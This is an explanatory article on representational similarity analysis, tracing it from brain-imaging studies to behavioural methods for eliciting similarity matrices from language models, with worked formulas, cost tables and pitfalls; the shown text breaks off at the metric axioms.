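# Representational similarity analysis as a behavioural probe of concept structure in language models

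## Representational similarity analysis in neuroscience

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by checking whether they treat the same pairs of items as alike. Neuroscientists introduced it under that name in 2008 to compare patterns of activity between people, between species, and between brains and computer models. Researchers have since applied it to language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots. They ask a model how alike various things are, then compare the table of answers with one from people, from another model, or from the same model under different instructions. Inferring from matching tables that two systems organise the concepts in the same way depends on several conditions, which brain-imaging laboratories met largely by default.

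### The correspondence problem

Suppose a person in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner looks at a photograph of a cat. The scanner tracks blood oxygen in the brain and returns a number for each voxel, a block of tissue a couple of millimetres across. A monkey looks at the same photograph while an electrode records the firing of a single cell in its brain, and over many sessions the experimenters collect such recordings from hundreds of cells. A computer model of vision, given the same photograph, produces an activation for each of its units. Each of these three lists of numbers is an activity pattern, and a researcher wants to know whether the patterns carry the same information about the cat.

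A list of voxel responses cannot be subtracted from a list of neuron responses, because the lists differ in length and units and there is no correspondence between individual voxels and neurons. Better anatomical data would not provide one. As Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, two individuals have different numbers of neurons, so a neuron-to-neuron match cannot exist even within one species.

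To compare two systems, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed in *Representational Similarity Analysis* that patterns be compared only within each system. For example, we can measure how much a brain's response to a cat differs from its response to a hammer. Doing this for all pairs gives each system a table with one row and one column per item. Because both systems received the same items, the two tables line up cell by cell. This is roughly like comparing a mileage chart with a chart of driving times. They use different units, but anyone can check whether the towns that are far apart on one are far apart on the other.

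### The procedure

1. Choose n items and present each of them to both systems.
2. For each item, record a pattern x: one number per channel, where a channel is a voxel, a neuron or a model unit.
3. Within each system, compute a dissimilarity for every pair of items. The classic choice is one minus the correlation of the two patterns across channels, d(i, j) = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ). It runs from 0 for patterns that rise and fall together, through 1 for unrelated patterns, to 2 for exact opposites. Together these values fill an n × n dissimilarity matrix. (A similarity matrix holds the same information reversed.)
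4. Keep only the cells above the diagonal. The diagonal compares each item with itself and the lower half repeats the upper, which leaves n(n − 1)/2 numbers.
5. Correlate that list of numbers with the corresponding list from the other system.

Written as a formula, with D for a system's dissimilarity matrix:

RSA(A, B) = corr( upper triangle of D_A , upper triangle of D_B )

Readers new to the method often confuse its two correlations. Step 3 correlates across channels within one system to produce a single cell of the matrix, and step 5 then correlates across pairs of items, between systems, to produce the final score.

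The choice of distance in step 3 can reverse which patterns count as similar. For example, the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), measured over three channels, have a correlation dissimilarity of 0 because they rise in proportion, while (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a dissimilarity of 2, the maximum. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the patterns as points in space, is about 34 for the first pair and under 3 for the second. Neither measure is wrong, so the experimenter has to decide whether the overall strength of a response is part of what the brain represents.

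The standard dissimilarity measures have changed since 2008. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) warn that the correlation measure can make two stimuli look very different even when the data cannot distinguish them. If neither stimulus evokes a real response, the recordings contain only noise, so their correlation is about zero and their dissimilarity is about 1. They consider the standard measures today to be the squared Euclidean distance and the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the measurements are noisy.

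### A worked example

Four items give six pairs. Suppose two systems have responded to a cat, a dog, a hammer and a saw, and that ranking the six dissimilarities in each system from smallest (1) to largest (6) gives this:

| Pair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 2 |
| hammer–saw | 2 | 1 |
| dog–hammer | 3 | 3 |
| dog–saw | 4 | 4 |
| cat–hammer | 5 | 6 |
| cat–saw | 6 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the orders, not the sizes of the distances. With m pairs and a rank difference δ for each, and no ties, it is

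ρ = 1 − 6 Σδ² / ( m(m² − 1) )

The rank differences are −1, 1, 0, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89, which means the two systems agree closely. Ranks are suitable when larger distances in one system should go with larger distances in the other, but there is no reason to expect the distances to be proportional. Pearson's correlation on the raw distances is a stricter test because it measures how closely the two sets follow a straight-line relation.

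Much of that 0.89 may come from the simple division between animals and tools. A third matrix with only two values, "small" for cat–dog and hammer–saw and "large" for the other four pairs, holds no information about whether the dog is nearer to the tools than the cat is. Its Spearman correlation with system A is still 0.83. Some of that is an artefact of the coefficient, since van den Bosch and colleagues note that Spearman's formula favours models that predict tied ranks. They recommend a variant, ρₐ, which averages Spearman's ρ over all the ways of breaking the ties at random, and on that measure the third matrix still scores 0.69. One coarse division of the items can therefore produce most of a respectable RSA score, which is why the 2008 experimenters also looked within their categories.

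### From similarity judgements to brain patterns

The mathematics came from psychology, where researchers developed multidimensional scaling (MDS) to analyse people's judgements of how alike things are. MDS takes a table of dissimilarities and places the items as points on a map, usually a flat one, so that distances on the map match the table as closely as possible. For System A above, placing the cat at (0, 0), the dog at (1, 0), the hammer at (5, 0) and the saw at (5.5, 1) gives distances of 1, 1.1, 4, 4.6, 5 and 5.6, in the same order as the table. No arrangement along a single line reproduces that order, so the map needs two dimensions. Its orientation is arbitrary, so anyone comparing two maps first has to rotate one to fit the other.

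*The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* traces these techniques from Richardson's work in 1938, through Torgerson's 1958 book, to what it calls breakthroughs by Roger Shepard in 1962 and Joseph Kruskal in 1964. All of this work aimed to recover the dimensions of perception from judged similarities.

Shepard also contributed the philosophical idea behind RSA when he and Susan Chipman proposed, in 1970, a *second-order isomorphism*, a match in structure between the relations among representations and the relations among the things they represent. For example, the brain's states for "cat" and "dog" would be more similar than its states for "cat" and "saw". This doesn't require a first-order isomorphism, in which each representation resembles the thing itself, so that the brain's representation of a square would have to be square.

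RSA keeps the second-order comparison Shepard and Chipman proposed, but applies it between two systems' representations instead of between a mind and the world. The world is only the source of the items, so two systems can match very well while both are wrong about the things they represent.

In 1998, a decade before RSA had its name, Shimon Edelman and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling to fMRI patterns from the human visual cortex. According to the review *Examining Similarity Structure*, the resulting map corresponded closely to one based on people's own judgements of perceptual similarity. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini added a general framework in 2008. They used dissimilarity matrices to compare brain measurements, behaviour and computational models, and they tested matches between matrices statistically, whereas earlier work had often used similarity analysis for visualisation.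 They demonstrated the framework by relating fMRI patterns from two visual areas of the human brain to models of varying complexity.

### The monkey–human comparison

A month later, Kriegeskorte and colleagues published the study that established the method's reputation. They tested whether monkeys and humans represent objects similarly in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region late in the visual pathway that processes whole objects. They used 92 colour photographs of human and animal faces and bodies, natural objects and artificial objects, each isolated on a grey background.

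Almost everything else differed between the two halves of the experiment. Two monkeys saw each image for about a tenth of a second in a rapid stream, while electrodes recorded from one cell at a time, 674 cells in all. Four humans saw each image for 300 milliseconds in an fMRI scanner, and the analysis used the 316 IT voxels that responded most strongly to objects in separate runs. The humans had to press a button when a small cross in the middle of the picture changed colour, but did not have to judge the images. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a fixed point.

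Across the 4,186 pairs of the 92 images, the monkey and human dissimilarities correlated at r = 0.49, and 10,000 random reshufflings of the image labels almost never produced a correlation as high (p < 0.0001). Multidimensional scaling, which used no category information, gave similar maps for the two species, with animate things on one side, inanimate things on the other, and faces and bodies in separate regions of the animate side.

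The flat maps lose a good deal of the structure, though. Distances on them correlated with the full dissimilarities at 0.78 for the humans and only 0.67 for the monkeys, so the study bases its statistical claims on the matrices.

A correlation of 0.49 means that one species' matrix accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the other's. Is the animate–inanimate split doing all the work? Kriegeskorte and colleagues recomputed the correlation within subsets of the images:

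| Pairs of images | Monkey–human correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both showing humans | 0.66 |
| Both showing non-human animals | 0.35 |
| Both faces, of any species | 0.31 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Both animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |

So the agreement also holds within the big categories, which is better evidence for a shared organisation than the headline figure. But it is weak among inanimate objects and disappears among human faces. The face subsets had only 12 images and 66 pairs each, which leaves little statistical power. One explanation Kriegeskorte and colleagues offer is that each species represents the faces of its own kind in a special way.

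A comparison within the human brain helps in interpreting these correlations. The matrix from early visual cortex, which handles simple features such as edges and had no visible category structure, correlated with the matrix from human IT at 0.38. This value is not directly comparable with 0.49 because the noise differs between the two comparisons. Still, it shows that matrices from two regions can correlate substantially even when only one has clear category structure. Distinguishing the regions required measuring that structure itself. The average dissimilarity of pairs that cross the animate–inanimate boundary exceeded the average for pairs that do not by 36 percentile points in IT, but by at most 7 in early visual cortex.

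One small result supports the idea that the matrices capture meaning as well as appearance. Each image's 91 dissimilarities to the other images were correlated across the two species. The correlation was lowest for an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only two images that the human subjects described as ambiguous in the debriefing.

### How RSA differs from regression and from centered kernel alignment

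Researchers can also learn a mapping from a model's units to voxels, by fitting a regression that predicts each voxel from a weighted sum of the units and testing it on new images. Regression can give large weights to a few useful units and ignore thousands of others, so a good fit shows that the information is somewhere in the model, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Basic RSA fits no weights and uses every channel as recorded, so a model will score badly if it contains the right distinctions but they contribute little to the overall differences between its patterns. Regression results also depend on direction, since one system may predict another well but be predicted poorly by it, whereas an RSA score is the same both ways. Regression also needs many images. If a model has as many units as there are images, and its patterns for those images are linearly independent, a linear fit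 can reproduce any brain data perfectly on the images used for fitting, so only its predictions for new images are informative.

Van den Bosch and colleagues describe hybrid versions of RSA that adjust the weights of a model's features before computing its matrix. Like regression, these versions must be tested on unseen data.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure popular for comparing artificial neural networks, is a much closer relative. In its linear form it also builds an item-by-item matrix for each system, but fills it with inner products of the patterns (multiply two patterns channel by channel and add up) after subtracting the average pattern. The score is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, K_A and K_B, treated as long lists of numbers:

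CKA(A, B) = Σ K_A K_B / √( Σ K_A² · Σ K_B² )

where each sum runs over all cells. A centred matrix of inner products and a matrix of squared Euclidean distances contain the same information, and a simple linear formula turns one into the other. The difference is in how the measures weight the cells. In a dissimilarity matrix the cat–dog cell and the cat–saw cell share the same measurement of the cat, so their errors go together, and ordinary correlation ignores this. Van den Bosch and colleagues show that a version of RSA which corrects for the shared errors is mathematically equivalent to linear CKA, given a simple assumption about the noise.

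The larger practical difference between the two methods is their input. Standard CKA starts from activity vectors, while RSA needs only a table of dissimilarities, which can come from any source, including a questionnaire.

### What the original setting supplied

The laboratory gave RSA four things that are easy to overlook because they came with the equipment.

First, the experimenters recorded the patterns directly. The human subjects in the 2008 study watched a coloured cross during the scans, and their matrix did not depend on how similar they would have said an eggplant is to a face, or on what they thought a questioner wanted.

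Second, the experimenter chose the distance measure. With one minus the correlation, the dissimilarity of cat to dog equals that of dog to cat by construction, and dissimilarity means the same thing in every cell of the matrix. A person or program asked about similarity applies its own standard, which may change from pair to pair.

The four subjects were also separate people, each with their own matrix. The disagreement among these matrices indicates how well any model could perform at best (the "noise ceiling").

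Finally, the measurements were noisy, and the experimenters repeated them. Each human subject completed 11 to 14 scanning runs, and the monkeys saw the image set about nine times per recording site. Repetition averages out error, and it also makes it possible to correct a bias that arises because noise pushes patterns apart in random directions and so inflates distances. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe how to do this by estimating the difference between two patterns twice, from independent parts of the data, and multiplying the two estimates. The errors then cancel on average, so two patterns that are truly identical get an average dissimilarity of zero. If there are no repetitions and the noise also varies from item to item, even the rank order of the dissimilarities can be wrong, and they advise changing the experiment.

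Representational similarity analysis included behaviour from the start, usually as another matrix to compare with the brain's. The MRC CBU, the Cambridge research unit where Kriegeskorte later worked, lists explicit dissimilarity judgements, how often people confuse two items, and reaction times as possible sources for this matrix. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) compared people's judgements with measured brain activity and found that people tend to judge two objects as similar when the objects evoke similar patterns in human IT. IT explained the judgements better than early visual cortex or a range of computational models did.

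### The move to sentence encoders

In the late 2010s, language researchers began applying RSA to sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. An early and clear example is *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2019). The usual technique at the time was probing, which involves training a small classifier on a network's internal activity to see whether it can identify, say, the grammatical subject. Abdou and colleagues objected that probing accuracy hits a ceiling. A classifier that perfectly separates A from B and C from D doesn't show whether the two pairs are equally far apart, whereas RSA preserves those distances.

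The study covered two encoders from 2018, BERT and ELMo. Both process text in layers, and each layer computes a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). The items were 2,368 sentences from newspaper articles, for which an existing data set contained the eye movements of ten readers. Averaging the hidden states over the words of a sentence gave one pattern per sentence at each layer. Comparing every pair of patterns then gave one 2,368 by 2,368 dissimilarity matrix per layer.

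They then correlated the two matrices row by row, rather than as wholes, which is the standard method. Each row lists one sentence's dissimilarities to all the others, so the correlation gives each sentence a score for how closely two layers match in which sentences they represent as similar to it. They hypothesised that the sentences people find hard to read would have the lowest scores.

The data supported this, but less strongly than the best result suggests. Agreement between two neighbouring middle layers of BERT correlated with readers' average fixation time at −0.88, compared with 0.66 for a standard score of syntactic complexity and −0.20 for word frequency. But −0.88 is the best result from all 276 possible pairings of BERT's 24 layers, and when Abdou and colleagues paired the top three layers of ELMo with those of BERT, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to −0.66. Sentence length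 may also contribute. They divided the reading times by it, but a longer sentence also averages more words into its pattern, and length is not among the linguistic features they tabulate.

For each sentence, the study uses only two reading times, the total time readers' eyes rested on the words and the time on the first pass, both averaged over the ten readers. It has no human similarity matrix, and the encoders' matrices come from hidden states, which are recorded as directly as the voltages from a monkey's neurons.

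## Building a similarity matrix from a language model's answers

Abdou and colleagues could compute their matrices from hidden states because anyone can download BERT and ELMo. The companies behind many leading chatbots do not release the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves), so outside researchers can only send text and read the replies. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compare this to the position of psychologists before modern neuroscience, who had to infer mental representations from behaviour.

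Researchers can ask a language model the same questions psychologists have asked people about how alike things are, then build a similarity matrix from its answers. This method, called behavioural RSA, works on any system that can answer the questions, including people.

In the monkey–human study, the experimenters computed the distance in each cell from two recorded patterns. The main change in a pairwise rating task is that the experimenter asks the model about both items in one question and enters its answer as the distance.

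In other elicitation tasks (question formats for building a matrix), the experimenter does some or all of the calculation. These tasks differ considerably in the resources and assumptions they require.

### Pairwise rating

In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) compared 15 language models with eight people who had rated the same 67 nouns for an earlier study of brain responses. The nouns name objects pictured in a 2008 experiment with monkeys and humans.

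Each run began with instructions to imagine taking part in a psychology experiment. The model then rated one pair of words at a time. For example, it was asked to "rate how related the two words 'zebra' and 'house' are" from 0 to 100 and to reply with just a number. In the sample run, GPT-4 gave zebra and house a 0, and garlic and radish a 40. Subtracting each rating from 100 turns the similarity matrix into a dissimilarity matrix.

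With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 67 words need at least 67 × 66/2 = 2,211 ratings. Ogg and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and every word with itself, which makes 67² = 4,489 questions per run. The main word experiment had 24 runs per model, or about 108,000 questions for one GPT model.

A run with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cost about $0.75 and took half an hour. Ogg and colleagues estimate that a person would need three hours, at $10 an hour, to judge each pair in only one order. Images cost much more at the time, and a run of 3,025 image pairs on GPT-4-Vision cost about $55 and took 13 hours.

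The task depends on the model understanding the question in the same way for every pair, which is doubtful here because the wording is inconsistent. The opening instructions list four ways for words to be related: they mean the same, one is a type of the other, one is a part of the other, or they occur in similar contexts, like "cook" and "soup". But the question on each trial is about how *related* the words are, while the ends of the scale are labelled "very similar" and "very dissimilar". A cook is closely related to soup but not at all similar to it. Ogg and colleagues also note that a model may not have kept the opening instructions in memory on later trials, in which case it had only the ambiguous version to go on.

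A model that rates each pair in a fresh conversation may also use the scale inconsistently. A person who has rated fifty pairs has some idea of what a 40 means, but the model has no earlier ratings to compare with, so a 40 for garlic and radish may not mean the same degree of relatedness as a 40 for another pair.

### Triplet choices

In a triplet task, the model is given an anchor and two options, and picks the option closer to the anchor. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), who used such a task in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, give the general form as "Which of the terms, A or B, is closer in meaning to C?" They point out that differences in how people use a rating scale can distort numerical ratings, and that a choice between two words avoids this problem.

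If a model picks "dog" over "hammer" as more similar to the anchor "cat", that single answer shows only that d(cat, dog) < d(cat, hammer). To build a matrix from many such inequalities, researchers use ordinal embedding to look for a position for each item so that the distances between items agree with as many of the model's choices as possible.

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) collected triplet judgements on 15 tools and 15 reptiles (including a toad and a salamander). Each triplet had an anchor and two options. They told the model to answer with one of the options and not the anchor, then asked which was "more similar in meaning" to the anchor. Thirty items allow 30 × 29 × 28/2 = 12,180 different triplets. They drew 3,600 at random and gave the same set to 18 people and to the models.

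The embedding works by trial and correction:

1. Give every item a starting position. In three dimensions, 30 items need 90 coordinates.
2. For each triplet, use the current positions to calculate how probable the observed choice was.
3. Move the points so as to make the whole set of choices more probable, and repeat until further moves no longer help.
4. Measure the straight-line distance between every pair of points and enter it in the matrix.

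Suresh and colleagues used the "crowd kernel" rule for step 2, which Omer Tamuz and colleagues published in 2011. For anchor a and options b and c it is

P(b) = ( μ + d²(a, c) ) / ( 2μ + d²(a, b) + d²(a, c) )

where μ is a small constant that stops the formula from giving near-certain predictions when a distance is close to zero. Suppose the cat currently lies 1 unit from the dog and 2 units from the hammer. Ignoring μ, the probability of choosing the dog is 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8. If the model chose the hammer, the formula gave that choice a probability of only 0.2, and the correction will tend to pull the hammer closer to the cat and push the dog away.

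Suresh and colleagues checked the positions by fitting them to 90% of the choices and predicting the rest. They correctly predicted 75% of the human choices and 78% of the choices made by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. People also agreed with each other 75% of the time.

Those accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem, because a map could reach them without representing similarities within a category, such as a tortoise being closer to a turtle than to a cobra. For any anchor, 14 of the other items belong to its own category and 15 to the other one. That makes 406 possible pairs of options, of which 14 × 15 = 210 contain one tool and one reptile. If the respondent always picks the option from the anchor's category, a map that encodes only which items are tools predicts all 210 of those trials correctly. Guessing gets half of the remaining 196 right on average, for a total of 308/406, or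 76%.

In about a quarter of random triplets, the anchor belongs to one category and both options belong to the other. In one sample trial, for example, the model has to choose whether a caiman or a tortoise is more similar to an anvil. These forced answers are used to fit the embedding in the same way as all the others.

Ordinal embedding also assumes that a few dimensions are enough and that the answers fit ordinary straight-line distances, so its output is always symmetric, even if the choices were not. The phrase "closer in meaning" also has more than one reasonable reading, because the question doesn't specify what kind of closeness counts. For the anchor "cat" with the options "rat" and "meow", Linhardt and colleagues report that most people chose "meow", while "cat" was nearer to "rat" in the hidden states of every pretrained model they tested (one trained only to predict text, without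 further tuning to follow instructions).

### Describing one item at a time

The model can describe each item separately, without comparing it to the others. This gives the experimenter a pattern xᵢ for each item, as in the original method, but the channels are answers to questions instead of voxels.

One method is feature listing. Suresh and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list the features of each tool and reptile, five times per item, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable word. They split the replies into simple statements, so that "has a long neck" became both "has neck" and "has long neck", and got 580 different features.

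A model's list of an item's features is an incomplete record of what the model would accept as true. The list for alligators may omit "has lungs" simply because the model listed teeth and a tail instead. In a second phase, verification, the model therefore answered a question about every feature for every item, such as "In one word, Yes/No: Are alligators ectothermic?" This takes 30 × 580 = 17,400 questions, some of them about implausible pairings such as alligators and wheels.

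Each item then has a row of 580 ones and zeros. The cosine similarity of two rows x and y is

cos(x, y) = Σ xₖyₖ / ( √Σxₖ² · √Σyₖ² )

which for ones and zeros is the number of shared features divided by the geometric mean of the two totals. If a cat and a dog have four features each and share three, the cosine is 3/4 and the cosine distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. If a hammer also has four and shares only "has a head" with the cat, the distance is 0.75.

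Verification increased the number of cells containing a 1 from 786 to 7,845 out of 17,400, or 45%. Many of the added 1s must be true features that GPT-3 had not mentioned before. But a tendency to answer "yes" would also add 1s, and it would make all the items look more alike. If two unrelated items each received "yes" at random on 45% of the features, their cosine similarity would be about 0.45.

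The feature-listing task assumes that every feature the model gives is worth listing and deserves equal weight, but GPT-3's list for "anvil" includes having wings. The results also depend on how the experimenter divides the text into features. Suresh and colleagues did not merge synonyms, so a property that GPT-3 phrased in three ways counts three times.

In another version the experimenter supplies the features. For *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 240 sentences, among them idioms, sarcastic remarks and slang such as "This food is gas". People and models rated each sentence from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether it is sarcastic. This takes 240 × 40 = 9,600 queries, and each sentence becomes a list of 40 numbers. The Euclidean distance between two lists,

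d(i, j) = √Σ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²

fills one cell of a 240 × 240 matrix.

Rating the pairs directly would have taken 28,680 queries. For n sentences and q questions, the attribute method needs nq queries and pairwise rating needs n(n − 1)/2, so the attribute method needs fewer whenever n is greater than 2q + 1, which here means more than 81 sentences.

The distances capture only the differences that the 40 questions measure, though. Two sentences with the same ratings have a distance of 0 even if they mean quite different things, and if ten of the questions are about whether a sentence is cheerful, cheerfulness is counted ten times. Bollepally and colleagues' set also includes "is this relevant to you?" and "Does this concern you?", which an undergraduate can answer easily, but it is much less clear what a truthful answer from a language model would look like.

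### Forced choice and free association

These two tasks measure similarity least directly. The researcher records which words the model associates with each item, and treats two items as similar if the model associates them with the same words. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used both tasks in *From Associations to Activations*, with 5,000 English nouns and eight models small enough to run on their own machines.

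In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word and up to 16 candidates and had to pick the two "most similar or closely related to the input word". In the worked example, the cue is "dog", the candidates include "banana", "violin", "cat" and "leash", and the answer is "cat, leash". For each cue, the other 4,999 nouns were shuffled and split into groups of up to 16, with one group per question. That makes 313 questions per cue and 5,000 × 313 = 1.565 million questions per model. Rating every pair would have taken 12.5 million ratings.

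In free association, the model produces its own words instead of choosing from candidates. It was told to "produce exactly five different single-word associations" for the cue, and was shown an example answer for "dog" that starts with "bark" and "leash". The prompt was run 126 times per cue at a temperature of 0.7, so that there would be up to 630 words for each cue, close to the 626 from forced choice.

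Both tasks lead to a count matrix, with a row for each cue and a column for each response. Here is a made-up one, with ten responses per cue:

| Cue | pet | tail | nail | thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| dog | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The cosine similarity of the raw rows is 0.97 for cat and dog and 0.38 for cat and hammer. All of that 0.38 comes from "thing", which the model gives equally often for every cue and which therefore doesn't help distinguish them.

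Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) removes this effect. It compares how often a cue and a response occur together with how often they would if responses had nothing to do with cues:

PPMI(i, j) = max( 0, log [ P(i, j) / ( P(i) P(j) ) ] )

Here P(i, j) is the share of all responses that fall in that cell, and P(i) and P(j) are the shares in its row and column. For cat and "tail", the cell holds 3 of the 30 responses, so P(i, j) = 0.1. The cat row holds 1/3 of the responses and the "tail" column holds 5/30, or 1/6, so the share expected by chance is 1/3 × 1/6 = 0.056. The ratio of observed to expected is 1.8, and its natural logarithm is 0.59. For "thing", the observed and expected shares are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Combinations rarer than chance would give negative values and empty cells would give minus infinity, so the formula replaces both with 0.

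| Cue | pet | tail | nail | thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |

The cosine is now 0 for cat and hammer and 0.67 for cat and dog. The cat-dog cosine fell because PPMI gives more weight to the stronger association of "tail" with the cat and "pet" with the dog. With counts this small, one different reply would change that cosine noticeably.

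In the forced-choice task, each candidate appears once per cue, so every cell is 0 or 1. If all the answers are valid, each row adds up to 626, and the PPMI weight of a chosen word reduces to log(5,000/c), where c is the number of cues for which the model chose it. A noun chosen for 1,000 cues gets a weight of 1.6, and one chosen for 50 gets 4.6.

The forced-choice count matrix is much denser than the free-association one. On average, a forced-choice row has about 610 filled cells out of 5,000, while a free-association row has only about 22 out of some 18,600, because a model repeats the same few words. If the filled cells fell at random, two forced-choice rows would have about 74 in common, and two free-association rows would almost always have none. Free association can therefore identify close neighbours, but it gives many pairs a similarity of zero and so cannot rank them. Schiekiera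 and colleagues think this is why forced choice matched the models' hidden states better.

Forced choice gets its fuller matrix partly by compulsion. The model has to pick two words from a group that contains nothing related to the cue, and may pick only two from a group that contains five close relatives. Its results depend on how the experimenter made up the groups, as Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge. Free association presupposes that the sampled words stand for something like what comes to mind. The instructions even told the models to order the words by how quickly they did so, which describes a person's experience and has no obvious counterpart in a program that produces the words one after another. (The order does not enter the counts.)

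### How the costs grow

Which task is affordable depends mostly on the number of items. This table applies the settings of the studies above to 67 words and to 5,000:

| Task | Queries for n items | n = 67 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rating, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 2,211 | 12.5 million |
| Triplets, all of them | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 | 143,715 | 62 billion |
| Feature verification, 580 features | 580n | 38,860 | 2.9 million |
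| Attribute rating, 40 questions | 40n | 2,680 | 200,000 |
| Forced choice, 16 candidates | n × (n − 1)/16, rounded up per cue | 335 | 1.565 million |
| Free association, 126 runs | 126n | 8,442 | 630,000 |

In practice, researchers ask only a sample of the possible triplets. Suresh and colleagues used 3,600, which they estimate is about ten times the minimum for an accurate three-dimensional map of 30 items. The feature row underestimates the count for large n, because more items bring more features to verify. The forced-choice figure for 67 words is tiny, but having at most ten choices per cue would produce a very coarse matrix.

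### Missing, malformed and bunched answers

Unlike a voxel measurement, which is always a number, a language model's answer may be an essay, a refusal or a word that was not among the options. For example, FLAN-UL2 replied "Dangerous" when Suresh and colleagues asked it whether a caiman or a crocodile is closer in meaning to a shovel.

The rate of invalid answers depends on the model. Linhardt and colleagues found that at most 7% of answers were invalid for most of the small models they tested, but the four models in the OpenELM family almost never answered in the required format. A purely behavioural study would therefore have revealed almost nothing about these four models' concepts. Measured by their hidden states, however, they agreed with the human majority on 77% to 81% of the triplets.

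In Ogg and colleagues' study, less than 1% of trials with GPT models failed, because the reply was wordy, the model replied that it was an AI and not a participant, or a content filter blocked the question. Mistral, an open model, explained its reasoning almost every time despite the instruction to give only a number. A researcher then has to extract the rating with a program, which can pick the wrong number. For example, "On a scale from 0 to 100, I would say 35" contains three numbers, and only the last is the rating.

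Even a low overall failure rate can distort the matrix if the failures fall on particular items. OpenAI's filter stopped some GPT-4o trials involving "pineapple", "woman" or "cow" when the model was answering under the surname Kim, Nguyen or Jeanbaptiste, presumably by mistake. Some open models had trouble with "gun" or "woman". Losing one word from a set of 67 removes 66 of the 2,211 pairs. If a model fails on a word because of its meaning, the missing cells are not a random sample.

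When a model's answer breaks the rules of the task, one remedy is to ask again. In the forced-choice task of Schiekiera and colleagues, 85% of first answers followed the rules. For the rest, they sent a repair prompt that restated the rules, then made up to five more attempts if necessary, with some randomness switched on. This raised the figure to 96% overall, and from 62% to 99% for one model, rnj-1. More than a third of rnj-1's data therefore came from a different prompt than the rest, and some of it from a different temperature. This is probably better than discarding those trials, but the matrix then combines answers collected under different conditions.

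Researchers can also word prompts to prevent problems, with mixed success. Bollepally and colleagues first simply asked for a rating from 1 to 10, then added the instruction "Do not respond with a number other than [1, 10]." The brackets can mean the whole range from 1 to 10, as in mathematics, or a list of two numbers, as in programming. A model that read them as a list would use only the ends of the scale.

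Valid answers can also be uninformative if many pairs get the same rating. The sample ratings that Ogg and colleagues print are all multiples of ten. These few examples don't establish how common such ratings are, but if a model gave only multiples of ten, it would use 11 points of the 101-point scale, and each value would cover an average of 201 of the 2,211 pairs. In the rating task of Suresh and colleagues, which has 435 pairs and a 7-point scale, at least 63 pairs must share the same rating. Averaging over several runs can separate some of the ties if the model's answers vary from run to run.

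A bigger worry is that ratings can cluster at the bottom of the scale. Ogg and colleagues found that the models whose ratings were closest to people's tended to give ratings near zero to words from different categories, such as "cow" and "phone". Their 67 words comprise 11 human, 16 animal, 21 natural and 19 man-made items, so 1,655 of the 2,211 pairs, or 75%, cross a category boundary. If a model rated all of those pairs at exactly 0, three quarters of its matrix would contain no information beyond the category labels. For images, Ogg and colleagues prompted the models to use the entire range of the scale, but GPT-4-Vision still produced what they call a very sparse matrix.

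### From answers to concept structure

Suppose the matrix is finished and it correlates well with a human one, as GPT-4o's did at 0.74 in the study by Ogg and colleagues. It is tempting to conclude that the model organises these concepts much as people do. The conclusion rests on five premises:

1. **The answers can be treated as distances.** A rating of cat against dog should match that of dog against cat, and equal ratings should mean equal similarity wherever they occur in the matrix. Ordinal embedding and the cosine and Euclidean formulas make symmetry automatic, which hides the problem if the answers themselves are inconsistent.
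2. **The matrix is measured reliably.** Asking again should give nearly the same matrix. Otherwise a low correlation may reflect noise, and a small difference between two models may mean nothing.
3. **A high correlation means shared concept structure.** Two matrices can also agree because of a confound, such as a coarse split between animals and tools or the fact that some words are more common than others.
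4. **The structure belongs to the model and not to the prompt.** If triplets and ratings lead to different matrices, or if a change of wording does, it is unclear which one describes the model's concepts.
5. **The answers reflect the model's internal representations.** A model might produce human-like ratings because its training text is full of statements about what resembles what, while its hidden states are arranged quite differently.

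Each premise can hold while others fail. For example, a model at temperature 0 may give identical answers on every run, which looks like perfect reliability, but still give a different matrix when "similar" replaces "related" in the question.

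## Whether similarity judgements behave like distances

The first premise, that we can treat a system's answers as distances, has a precise meaning. A mathematical distance δ obeys three rules, called the metric axioms, for any items a, b and c:

- Minimality: δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0. Every item is at distance zero from itself, and no other item is closer.
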